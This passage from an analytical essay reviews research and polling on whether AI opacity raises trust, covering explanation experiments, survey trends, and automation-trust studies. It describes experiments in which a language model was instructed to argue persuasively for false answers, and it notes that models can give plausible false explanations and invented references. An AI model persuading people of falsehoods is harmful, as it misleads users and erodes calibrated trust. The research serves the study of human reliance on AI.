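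One reason for the differences may be that people want an explanation mainly when they have something to complain about. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) gave students different amounts of information about how an algorithm had produced their grades in peer assessment, where students mark one another's work. Students whose grades were lower than they had expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of the procedure. Adding information about the outcomes removed that benefit. The amount of information did not affect the attitudes of students whose grades met their expectations.

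Kizilcec's result would make sense if an explanation reassures a disappointed student that the procedure is fair, while further detail gives her something to dispute. A student who sees that her classmates gave her 85 and the algorithm reduced it to 78 may focus on the missing 7 marks instead of the procedure. But the sample was small. WARC, a marketing information service, reports 103 students, and Kizilcec had to divide them by both how much information they received and whether their grades disappointed them.

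Pinzger (2025), in *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking*, looked for a similar limit in business forecasting. Participants played the chief executive of a toy company, received one sales forecast from a product manager and another from a data scientist's algorithm, and reported how much weight they gave each. In an experiment with 90 people, those who read almost nothing about the algorithm gave it a weight of 47%, compared with 60% for those who read a short explanation and 59% for those who read a long one with examples.

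Pinzger suggests that reliance rises with more explanation to an optimum and may then decline. The evidence supports the rise and a levelling-off, but not the decline. The difference between the short and long explanations was far from statistically significant, and it disappeared when he calculated the weights from the forecasts people actually made. The rise should also be treated with some caution, because explaining the algorithm had no significant effect in an earlier experiment with 196 people (57% with the explanation and 56% without). Pinzger thinks an attempt to put those participants in an analytic or intuitive frame of mind may have interfered. In both experiments, the explanations covered only the algorithm, and an equally long account of the product manager's methods might have restored some of the weight people gave him.

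Neither Pinzger nor Haubitz and colleagues told participants after each decision whether the advice had been right. Other researchers have compared this kind of feedback directly with explanations. Both studies also used explanations supplied by the researchers, whereas a language model can write a persuasive but false explanation of its own answer.

### Explanations that change nothing

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports a study of 1,921 people (average age 26) in 20 countries. They read 12 short scenarios and rated how likely they were to trust and recommend the algorithm in each. Half the scenarios had low stakes, such as recommending a restaurant, and half had high stakes, such as supporting a court's decision or controlling the brakes of a self-driving car. For each participant, either the low-stakes or the high-stakes scenarios included an extra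 sentence about how the algorithm worked. On its own, the extra sentence had no significant effect.

This is weak evidence that explanations don't matter, because the sentences explained so little. The one about the restaurant app mentioned "clustering learning methods" and claimed high accuracy. Clustering means grouping similar items, but few people choosing a restaurant would know that, and the researchers suspect that the jargon was too technical. The sentence also combined an explanation with a claim about reliability, so if it had raised trust, it would have been hard to tell which of the two was responsible. The result does suggest that a technical term and an unsupported assurance that the system works do little to raise trust.

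General information about AI did no better in the Italian study. Before rating any systems, participants read about the history of AI, its technical abilities or how to make tiramisu. Guidi and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the three groups. The texts on AI did not describe the systems that participants rated, so readers had little reason to change their minds about them.

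*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. If opacity generally raised trust, the correlation should have been negative.

Opacity could still raise trust in some cases despite the correlation. In Haubitz and colleagues' study, explanation lowered reliance on the average by 13 points and raised reliance on the neural network by 6. The mean effect, a loss of about 3 points, describes neither result. A correlation can also arise even if explanation has no effect, because someone who is pleased with a system may rate it as both clear and trustworthy.

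### Does knowledge make people more discerning?

An average can also hide differences between people. In the 20-country study, participants answered 14 questions about statistics. Those with higher scores trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high and more when the stakes were low. In the study's statistical model, someone who answered every question correctly would rate a high-stakes algorithm about 0.6 points lower, on a 0-to-5 scale, than someone who got them all wrong. The person with the perfect score would rate a low-stakes algorithm higher than the other person would, by about 0.6 points if the scenario included the sentence about its workings and about 0.25 points if it did not. So the sentence seems to have had some influence on people who knew enough statistics to make sense of it, at least when the stakes were low.

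Tully and colleagues found a similar split: knowledgeable people were keener on AI for checking sources but less keen on it for writing editorials. Both results suggest that knowledge makes people more selective about AI, and neither shows a general loss of trust. In the 20-country study, however, each extra point of self-rated familiarity with algorithms, data and AI was associated with about half a point more trust. Using AI may make people comfortable with it, or people who trust it may use it more. Neither explanation requires them to understand it.

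Selective trust is not necessarily well calibrated, because higher stakes do not in themselves make an algorithm less accurate. Neither team checked whether AI was better at the tasks that knowledgeable people preferred to give it. Checking sources is a questionable task to give a language model, because such models tend to invent references.

To test whether knowledge improves calibration, researchers would need systems whose accuracy they had already measured. If knowledge helps, people who know more about AI should show better resolution, meaning that their expectations rise more steeply from the weakest system to the strongest. If knowledge only makes people warier, those who know more should expect less of every system.

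Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, want schools to teach calibrated trust. In one example, pupils sort animal cards, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree and write a program that applies them. They then change the rules and explain what the program does. Haritz and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI literacy tends to lower trust in black-box systems, while seeing a practical use for AI increases reliance. They do not test whether their lessons improve calibration.

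They also argue that people who do not understand how a machine-learning system works have no principled basis for deciding when to rely on it, but this is too strong. A cardiologist who has seen how often an ECG model was right about patients like hers has a good basis, even if nobody can explain the scores. Understanding is most useful when the track record doesn't apply, for instance with a patient unlike anyone in the tests, because it may help her judge whether the model is likely to fail.

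### Why a harder task is not a more opaque one

Bogert and colleagues (2021), cited by Pinzger, found that people also tend to favour algorithms more as tasks become more difficult. This does not show that opacity raises trust, even though the hardest tasks often go to the most complicated systems. Difficulty concerns how well a person could do the task alone, which is separate from how well she can follow the system.

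Suppose a program estimates the number of people in a photograph and is usually within 10% of the right answer. If there are 12 people in the picture, you can count them yourself and ignore the program. If there are 2,000, your own guess might be off by 40%, and you would be wise to use the program's. The program is equally opaque in both cases, but you rely on it more for the large crowd because your own guess is less accurate.

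An experimenter could separate the effect of difficulty from that of hidden workings by giving people easy and hard photographs and explaining the program to half of the people. If only difficulty matters, people will rely on the program more for the large crowds whether or not they have read the explanation. The distinction also affects how we read Kissinger's prediction. As AI takes on problems that people cannot solve, they will probably rely on it more, even if they can see every step of its reasoning.

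### When hiding the workings changes trust

The best explanation of the experiments is that people who cannot see how a system works guess, and that hiding the workings raises trust when the guess is more flattering than the truth would seem. This would explain why participants gave more weight to an average when they did not know it was one. A bank that scores loan applicants by adding up five numbers might also find that people trust the score more when the formula is hidden, however well it predicts who repays.

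Hiding an AI's workings lowers trust when people imagine something worse than the truth, as they apparently did with the neural network. It also lowers trust when people get a bad result and suspect unfairness, as Kizilcec's disappointed students did. An applicant who gets a loan may never wonder how the bank decided, but one who is refused will, and the bank's silence gives her no reason to think the decision was fair.

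Hiding an explanation should make little difference when it gives people no reason to revise their guess. This would apply to the restaurant app's line about clustering and to students who got the grade they expected. It may also be why Pinzger's long explanation had no more effect than his short one, which had already given the main points.

None of these experiments tested the version of Kissinger's prediction that seemed most plausible, in which opacity adds to trust only when a system is already astonishing. A sales forecast, for example, inspires little awe. The evidence about awe comes from Tully and colleagues, who varied the task but not the explanation, so the effect of opacity on trust in the most capable systems remains unknown.

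Without waiting for an answer, a company can test descriptions of its system on customers, publish the ones that impress them and leave out any part that sounds too simple. If the pattern in these experiments holds generally, both tactics will raise trust regardless of how often the system is right.

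## Has public trust risen as AI has grown more capable and harder to follow?

The experiments left open how much people trust the most capable systems, and opinion polls allow a rough check. Language models have become far more capable in the past few years, and most people understand how they work no better than before. If awe at such machines raises trust, more people should now say they trust AI.

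### More use but no more trust

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a telephone poll of 1,562 American adults on 3–7 April 2025. In it, 22% thought they could trust "the information generated by AI" most or almost all of the time, and 37% had used AI to research topics they were curious about. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March 2026. The share who had used AI for research had risen to 51%, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time.

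Two polls of this size could miss a rise in trust of three or four points, but not a large one. The rise in use is less certain than it looks, because Quinnipiac University's (2026) comparison of the two polls shows that interviewers read out a different list of activities each time, and the share of people who gave no answer fell from 11% to 4%. Even if all 7 of those points had gone to research, half of the 14-point increase would remain.

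The full range of answers shows little sign of the split DeGraff expected between blind trust and suspicion. The share answering "almost all of the time" fell from 4% to 3%, and the share answering "hardly ever" rose from 24% to 27%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

That year, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Worries like these may have lowered trust while something else raised it, so the flat trend in trust does not prove that opacity had no effect.

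The trend is also hard to reconcile with the view that public trust already follows reliability, since better systems should then have earned more trust. Perhaps reliability improved only a little, as it did in the tests of AI agents described earlier. Or perhaps people's expectations rose, but the poll's four possible answers were too coarse to show it. Someone who used to expect 55 correct answers in 100 and now expects 70 might choose "only some of the time" on both occasions.

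### Why people use AI they do not trust

In the 2026 poll, 51% of Americans had used AI for research, but only 21% trusted its information most of the time, so at least 30% had used it without trusting it that much. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking". A year earlier, trust was almost the same, and his colleague Brian O'Neill found this reassuring because it suggested that people were sceptical of what AI told them.

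O'Neill's reading fits the numbers at least as well. Someone who asks a chatbot for five books on the Ottoman Empire and then looks each one up in a library catalogue has used AI for research but hardly needed to trust it. People who tried a chatbot once and gave up are also counted as users in the question about use.

Sarah Kreps and colleagues described a similar gap in their 2023 article *Exploring the artificial intelligence "trust paradox"*. They asked Americans about AI in self-driving cars, surgery, armed drones, police surveillance and social media moderation, and found that people were more willing to see it used than to trust it, most clearly for police surveillance. Several attitudes helped explain the gap, including fear of missing out, hope that later versions would be more trustworthy and a sense that the benefits outweighed the risks.

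This is a paradox only if people must trust a technology before they will use it, and Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance gives no reason to think they must. Police surveillance is also an odd test of the idea, because its supporters usually don't act on the system's output themselves and may not expect it to wrongly identify them.

Usefulness alone seems to account for much of AI's appeal. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 687 Americans for the main reason they rated AI's benefits for society as high or very high. The most common kind of answer, at 41%, was that AI makes people more efficient. People can value the time AI saves them even if they check its results, as long as checking is quicker than doing the work.

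People who use AI more also tend to trust it more. In Quinnipiac University's 2025 poll, 43% of people who used AI very often trusted its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 23% of those who used it sometimes, 21% of those who used it rarely and 11% of those who never used it. Either use builds trust or people who already trust AI use it more. The flat trend in overall trust does little to show which. If the share of very frequent users had risen from 16% to 30% while trust within each group stayed the same, overall trust would have risen only to about 25%, a change two such polls could barely detect.

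### Do the people who know least trust AI most?

In the same polls, people who felt they knew least about AI trusted it least, the opposite of what we would expect if people trusted AI because it mystifies them. In 2025, 7% of people who said they knew hardly anything about AI trusted its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 39% of those who said they knew a great deal. The figures for 2026 were 12% and 25%. Only about 190 people in each poll claimed to know a great deal, so the drop from 39% to 25% may be partly chance.

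These figures do not necessarily contradict Tully and colleagues, because feeling knowledgeable is different from scoring well on a test. Feeling knowledgeable does not make people relaxed about AI either. In 2026, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

Specialists are a better test because they know the most about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a 2024 Pew survey in which 84% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the American public. The figures for its effect on how people do their jobs were 73% and 23%. The experts' knowledge had not put them off AI, though they had chosen to work on it and so were probably optimistic from the start. The question also concerned AI's future effects more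 than trust in it today.

### Answers, technology and companies

A person can trust a chatbot's answers without trusting the company that makes it, and vice versa. Polls on "trust in AI" measure different kinds of trust, which their headlines often blur. The Quinnipiac question is about answers. In its yearly survey, the polling company Ipsos asks whether people trust AI not to discriminate, which is about the technology, and whether they trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data. The 2025 round covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries from 21 March to 4 April. The public relations firm Edelman asks about trust in AI companies, and Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024) reports five years of Edelman's figures.

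| What people were asked to trust | Where | Earlier | Later | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated information, most or almost all of the time | US | 22% (2025) | 21% (2026) | Quinnipiac University |
| AI not to discriminate or show bias | About 30 countries | 56% (2023) | 55% (2025) | Stanford HAI |
| Companies that use AI to protect personal data | About 30 countries | 50% (2023) | 48% (2025) | Stanford HAI |
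| AI companies | Worldwide | 61% (2019) | 53% (2024) | Axios |
| AI companies | US | 50% (2019) | 35% (2024) | Axios |

Trust in the technology hardly changed, and trust in AI companies fell. The countries in the Ipsos survey changed from year to year, so differences of a point or two mean little. Other opinions about AI did shift. The share of people who said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said such products make them nervous rose from 39% to 52%. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, a page that includes results from its 2026 survey of 32 countries, says opinions about AI are changing more slowly than the technology.

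*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) covers a longer period, comparing survey results from 17 countries with those from an earlier survey conducted before ChatGPT's release. People had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it as its use grew. This is the most direct evidence against the simple form of Kissinger's prediction, because he and his co-authors expected people to accept ChatGPT without question.

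Trust in companies may have fallen for reasons unrelated to how AI works. Edelman (2025) attributes the unease to fears about jobs and a poor understanding of what ordinary consumers gain. His firm's next global survey covered 33,938 people in 28 countries in October and November 2025 (Edelman, 2026). It found that trust in technology companies had fallen by another 3 points, though it rose in China (Jones, 2026). Many of those companies do not build AI.

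However, Laughlin (2026), in *AI Trust Report 2026*, found that trust in ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Gemini had risen by April 2026 in nearly every country tracked by the polling company Morning Consult, which asks people how much they trust particular brands "to do the right thing". Distrust was concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. People may be warming to the products they use while staying wary of the industry, much as voters often like their own representative more than the legislature.

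Familiarity could also raise the share of people who trust a brand simply because more people form an opinion of it, even if nobody who already had an opinion becomes more trusting. Suppose 30 people in 100 trust a chatbot, 20 distrust it and 50 have no opinion. A year later, 45 trust it, 30 distrust it and 25 have no opinion. The share who trust it has risen by 15 points, but among those with an opinion it was 60% in both years.

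### Why countries differ

Trust in AI varies much more between countries than it has changed over time. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, 53% of employees said they trusted AI for work. Stanford HAI reports that trust was between 40% and 48% in most of North America and Europe, and far higher in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where more than 80% of employees used AI regularly. The survey was conducted online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, but the national differences held after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

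This pattern doesn't fit easily with the finding by Tully and colleagues that people were more receptive to AI in countries with less AI expertise, because China has one of the largest AI industries in the world and is among the most trusting countries. ChatGPT's workings are just as hidden from a user in Singapore as from one in Chicago, so the gaps in trust between countries that use the same products must come from differences in the users or their circumstances, not from opacity itself.

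Confidence in government regulation may help explain why trust in AI differs between countries. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 81% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest of the 30 countries. People who expect officials to catch dangerous products have more reason to trust the products on sale. An OECD chapter on AI in public services also links some features of public governance to more positive expectations of government AI. Differences in economic growth, news coverage and people's tendency to agree with survey statements could also matter, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

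### What people say they want

Large majorities want businesses to be more open about their use of AI. In the Ipsos survey, 79% said that products and services should have to disclose their use of AI, and in the 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, 76% said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about how they use it. Neither question was about explaining AI's decisions. A bank can tell applicants that an AI scored them without explaining why they got the scores they did.

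People are also wary of AI in some decisions where an impartial machine might seem most attractive. In the 2025 poll, only 27% were comfortable with banks using AI to screen loan applications, and 30% with companies using it to screen job applicants. These figures should have been higher if many people trusted machines for seeming unprejudiced. However, the poll had no question about human loan officers, and people might be no more comfortable with them.

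The 2026 poll included a question about a hypothetical AI tool proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Even with such a tool, 81% wanted to rely on both the AI and a human, 14% on a human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Few people rejected the AI, since 84% wanted it involved in some way, though O'Neill saw the responses as a lack of trust in AI.

People who chose the combination may care just as much about accuracy, because the question did not say whether the AI would do better alone or with help. Suppose the AI misses 5 tumours in 100, the doctor misses 10, and both miss the same 2. If the hospital follows up anything either of them spots, it will miss only those 2, though it will have more false alarms. If the doctor can overrule the AI and often does so wrongly, the pair may do worse than the AI alone. People who pictured the first arrangement had a good reason to want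 both. Others may have wanted a person who could answer questions or take the blame.

The scan question did not mention explanations, so it cannot show whether people would accept a more accurate system that nobody can follow. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues tested this directly in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Across seven studies with 2,475 people, participants preferred AI systems whose decisions people could understand, and thought understanding mattered most when the stakes were high and resources were scarce. But in those same conditions, they put accuracy first if they could not have both.

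In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Sabine van der Veer and colleagues describe two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public. The jurors spent five days on the subject, then voted between systems that were more accurate and systems that were easier to explain. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight for recruitment and criminal justice. Their reasons for valuing explanations included helping people learn from decisions and letting others notice bias.

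With only 36 jurors, the votes are a poor estimate of what the whole country would choose, but the jurors had thought about the question far longer than people do in a telephone survey. The split makes sense if people want explanations most where they cannot easily tell whether a decision was right. A later scan can confirm a stroke, but an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The jurors and the participants who faced Nussberger and colleagues' trade-offs were also given each system's accuracy as a fact. Members of the public seldom know how accurate a system is and have to rely on whoever measured it.

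### How much a poll can settle

Small changes in a poll's wording can affect its results more than a year of progress in AI. In spring 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 44% told Pew that they trusted it to regulate AI effectively. The two polls also chose their respondents differently, so wording may not account for the whole gap. Quinnipiac found in 2025 that 59% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in "medical advances". In 2026 it asked about "health care" instead, and the figure was 43%. Because the wording changed, we can't tell how much of that difference reflects a change in opinion.

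The polls make it hard to believe that opacity has raised trust across the whole public by enough to outweigh everything else that affects it. A smaller effect could be hidden, because AI's capability, its uses and the news about it all changed at once. The next polls will be no easier to interpret, because if trust falls, the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026 will be an obvious explanation whether or not opacity raises trust.

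Changes in trust would be easier to measure if surveys repeated the same questions. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), for example, tracked Americans' use of AI in April, August and November 2025 but asked about trust in the information AI provides only in November. An even better survey would ask the same people every year how many answers in 100 they expect a named chatbot to get right on a stated task, such as finding the dose of a common medicine. Researchers could then test the chatbot on that task and see whether expectations had moved closer to its performance.

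Hospitals and governments can also use polls and juries to learn what people want from AI, and they have good reason to provide it where possible. But a majority can be wrong about what deserves its trust. If 90% of patients said they would trust a diagnosis only when the system explained it, a hospital would have a reason to offer explanations, but it would still have to check how often the diagnoses were right.

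## Does trust follow performance when people can see it?

Few people keep count of how often a chatbot has been right, so polls cannot show whether a visible track record would change their trust. Research on automation is more useful because factory operators, pilots and drivers watch the same machine work for hours and sometimes see it fail. More recently, experimenters have given people AI advice, told only some of them whether it was correct, and compared how closely each group followed later advice.

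### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three bases of trust in a machine. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. A driver might trust a navigation system because it has never sent her the wrong way, because she knows it uses live traffic reports, or because its maker designed it for city driving and she is in a city.

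Opacity removes most of the second basis for trust, an understanding of how the system works. According to Lee and See, operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and think them equal to the job, but hardly any user of a language model can judge that. Users can still base their trust on the model's results and on their beliefs about what it is for. They can also infer one basis from another. A long run of good results suggests a sound method, so users can come to trust a process they have never seen.

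Lee and See draw on research about trust between people to argue that trust is robust when it has several bases and can be fragile when it has only one. If the same is true of AI, trust in an opaque system should be more volatile than trust in a system that people understand, because users of the opaque system can't tell from its workings whether an error was a fluke.

New users have no results to judge by. In one set of experiments, operators who read a description of the automation's purpose began with faith in it and only later judged it by how dependable and predictable it was. Someone opening a chatbot for the first time is in much the same position, with only the company's description and her friends' opinions to go on. Hearsay can also offset the effects of experience. Lee and See cite a study in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated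 how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

### Operators at a simulated dairy

Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray ran the experiments on faith, which they describe in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Operators supervised a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in its automatic controls. Their ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

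Operators also lost more trust over a small fault with unpredictable results than over a large but constant one. This is sensible, because an operator can correct a pump that always delivers 10 litres a minute too little by setting it 10 litres higher, but she has to keep checking one that is wrong by up to 3 litres in either direction with no pattern.

FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, by Lee and colleagues in 2021. It records the attempt as a failure because the new data did not follow the original patterns. Many other studies in Lee and See's review also found that faults reduce trust, so that broader finding doesn't depend on Muir and Moray, but the finding about harmless faults is less secure.

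Trust also takes time to adjust. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe how it changes after a fault. The simplest equation of this kind is:

rate of change in trust = (trust that current performance supports − present trust) ÷ time constant

Suppose an operator's trust in a machine is 80 on a 100-point scale when a lasting fault reduces the level of trust its performance supports to 40. If half the gap closes every ten minutes, her trust will be 60 after ten minutes, 50 after twenty and 45 after thirty. She overtrusts the machine for a while, even though her trust is falling toward the right level. In one study, a time-series model of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on automation.

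Repairing a machine may not fully restore trust in it. An operator who has taken over a pump by hand can no longer see how well the automatic controller would run it, so she can't learn that the controller has improved. Early experience has a lasting effect for similar reasons. A person who starts out slightly more trusting than another may switch the automation on, see it succeed and trust it more, while the other leaves it off and learns nothing about it. Someone who gave up on a chatbot three years ago because it invented a reference may still be judging it by that version.

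### Misuse, disuse and complacency

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the two ways of relying badly on automation their standard names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when it is inappropriate, and disuse is rejecting automation that could help. Overtrust can lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse. Lee and See's examples of misuse include the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take control as it crashed the plane.

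Misuse is a particular danger with machines that nearly always work. People with several tasks stop watching a reliable machine closely and miss its rare failures, a pattern researchers call complacency. In one experiment, people who only had to monitor the automation detected almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks detected far fewer when its reliability was high and constant. The researchers wondered whether inexperienced participants or an unrealistically high failure rate explained the result, but they found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with rare faults.

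A trusting personality does not seem to be the cause. In another experiment, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of failures when reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. Participants were also much better at detecting failures after taking over a monitoring task from the automation for ten minutes.

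Some complacency may be reasonable. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 cases and each check takes a minute. The user must spend nearly 17 hours checking to catch one failure, which is worthwhile if the failure could kill someone but not if it would only delay her by five minutes. Moray similarly argued that operators who monitor imperfectly may be weighing the effort of monitoring against the chance of failure. So someone whose trust exactly matches a system's reliability will still miss some failures, and a hospital or airline that must catch every failure needs safeguards besides well-calibrated staff.

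### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People do not simply follow performance, and medicine is an example. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared algorithms with clinicians at predicting health-related outcomes. The algorithms did better in 64 studies, about equally well in another 64, and worse in 8. Yet few clinicians used algorithms for such predictions.

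Psychologists call this reluctance algorithm aversion. The best-known evidence comes from Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people resisted algorithmic forecasters even when they outperformed human ones, and lost trust in an algorithm after seeing it fail. Jennifer Logg and colleagues are usually cited for the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. In *Decoding algorithm appreciation*, Mahmud, Islam and colleagues (2024) define it as relying on algorithms or tending to rely on them. This definition includes people who follow a bad algorithm, so neither term indicates whether a person's trust is deserved.

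Telling people how well an algorithm performs has had mixed results. Mahmud and colleagues describe one study in which people avoided a medical algorithm even though they had read that it outperformed humans, and another in which people were more willing to take an algorithm's advice once they knew its record. In their own study, 327 people made predictions in written scenarios. People who knew more about algorithms in general trusted them more, and this link was stronger among those who had also learned about the particular algorithm's performance. Perhaps a track record matters more to people who have some idea what it measures.

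One visible error should usually reduce trust only slightly. If you have seen a system get 18 of 20 answers right, its record is 90%. One more error makes that 18 of 21, or about 86%, so it is reasonable for your trust to fall by about 4 points. If you would get only 70% right yourself, it still makes sense to follow the system.

People may lose much more trust than this because they expected a machine to be perfect, or because they judge it more harshly than they judge themselves. Lee and See cite an experiment in which automation built from participants' own behaviour performed exactly as well as they did, yet participants still had more confidence in themselves. In another study, errors by a car's navigation aid reduced trust more among drivers who knew the city than among those who didn't.

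People can also underrate a good system because they notice some errors more than others. Suppose that in 100 cases an AI is wrong on 20 and a doctor is wrong on 30, including 12 that both get wrong. The AI is then wrong on 8 cases that the doctor got right, and the doctor is wrong on 18 that the AI got right. She is likely to remember the 8 because she knew the answer and saw the AI get it wrong. She learns of her own 18 errors only if someone tells her the outcome.

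But a large loss of trust after a single error is sometimes justified. If a pocket calculator shows that 2 + 2 = 5, its owner should throw it away, because a working calculator never does that. A weather forecaster's error is much weaker evidence about the next forecast. Users of an opaque AI often cannot tell which kind of error they have seen, so some of what looks like aversion may be a reasonable response to not knowing what else is wrong.

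### Explanations compared with results

Ahn and colleagues tested whether people rely on AI more when they see why it made a prediction or when they see how the prediction turned out. They recruited 800 people for one experiment and 711 for another. Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events, including their ages and ratings of each other, and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own.

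Some participants also saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions, either overall or for that couple. Others learned, after each revised estimate, whether the couple had gone on a second date. A third group received both the chart and the outcomes, and a fourth received neither. The researchers measured reliance with the weight on advice, as Haubitz and colleagues did in their forecasting study, and called it "behavioral trust".

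The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the effect of each kind of information on that weight, in standard deviations. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

| Information added to the AI's estimate | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of each prediction | 0.163 to 0.443 | 0.103 to 0.439 |
| Factors that mattered across all predictions | 0.009 to 0.289 | −0.078 to 0.257 |
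| Factors that mattered for this couple | −0.004 to 0.273 | −0.030 to 0.304 |

Outcome feedback clearly increased reliance in both experiments, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The explanations probably helped a little, but only one of the four intervals excludes zero, and that result depended on how the researchers calculated the weights. The intervals for feedback and explanations overlap, so the evidence that feedback works is stronger than the evidence for how much better it works than explanations. Combining the two produced no benefit beyond their separate effects.

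Feedback had a smaller effect on accuracy. The AI's advice reduced participants' errors by 14.6% without feedback or an explanation, and by 18.5% with feedback alone. This difference was statistically significant in only one of the two experiments. The advice improved 57% of estimates in both conditions. With feedback, the average improvement was larger, but 23% of estimates got worse instead of 21%, and these got worse by more. Participants seem to have learned to follow the AI's advice more closely, but not to judge when they should.

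Participants also reacted to individual outcomes. Feedback generally increased reliance from one couple to the next, but those whose answers got worse when they followed the AI relied on it less for the next couple. This reduced their accuracy, since the AI was better than they were on average. A single outcome is weak evidence of an AI's reliability. If an AI correctly gives each of ten couples a 70% chance of a second date, about three won't have one, and each of those three will look like an error.

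Ahn and colleagues tested only one style of chart for each kind of explanation and used one rather light-hearted task, so better explanations might do more. Feedback raised reliance on this AI because the AI was better than the participants and the feedback was mostly favourable, so the results do not show that feedback raises trust in every AI. Researchers need to test an AI that performs badly to find out whether trust also falls when performance is poor.

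### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments using assistants that were right every time, half the time or never. In each experiment, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth at the same size is smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those five again.

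The researchers instructed a language model to argue for a given answer, true or false, as persuasively as it could. The first four conversations established its record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people adopted its answer.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback after each conversation | Followed adviser that had always been right | Followed adviser that had been right half the time | Followed adviser that had always been wrong |
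|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | AI | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (420 students) | AI | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (386 online adults) | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 (386 online adults) | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant had felt unsure about. With feedback, people followed the assistant that had always been right more often than the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, its record made no difference. But people who had just learned that an assistant was wrong four times in a row still took its advice 61% of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 40%. Across the whole first experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76% after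 the conversation, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

The third experiment was a harder test because the assistant always argued for the wrong answer on the last question, which was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Jones and colleagues also assigned feedback at random, which they had not done before because the first two experiments took place at different times. Among participants who received feedback, 67% followed the assistant with a perfect record and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

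The 67% is evidence that trust can follow a track record, but all those people gave up a correct answer for a false one. Their trust was reasonable given what they had seen, but it made them easier to mislead when the assistant changed. This is like complacency in a cockpit, except that the students became complacent within only four conversations.

Some participants in the third experiment saw a one-line hint from the assistant instead of having a conversation with it. They followed the assistant much less often than those who had a conversation, but feedback had a similar effect. With feedback, 25% followed hints that had always been right and 6% followed hints that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People can apparently learn whether a source is worth following without rapport or argument.

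### Errors that people notice but don't hold against the assistant

In the third experiment, reliance on the assistant that was always wrong was much lower with feedback (21% compared with 48%), and reliance on the assistant that was always right was higher (67% compared with 38%). The first result is what we would expect if people overtrust opaque systems because they don't notice errors, but feedback should then hardly affect reliance on an excellent system. People who cannot check an assistant seem to miss its successes as well as its failures.

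Participants without feedback did notice some errors. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But they later relied on the bad assistant as much as the good one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

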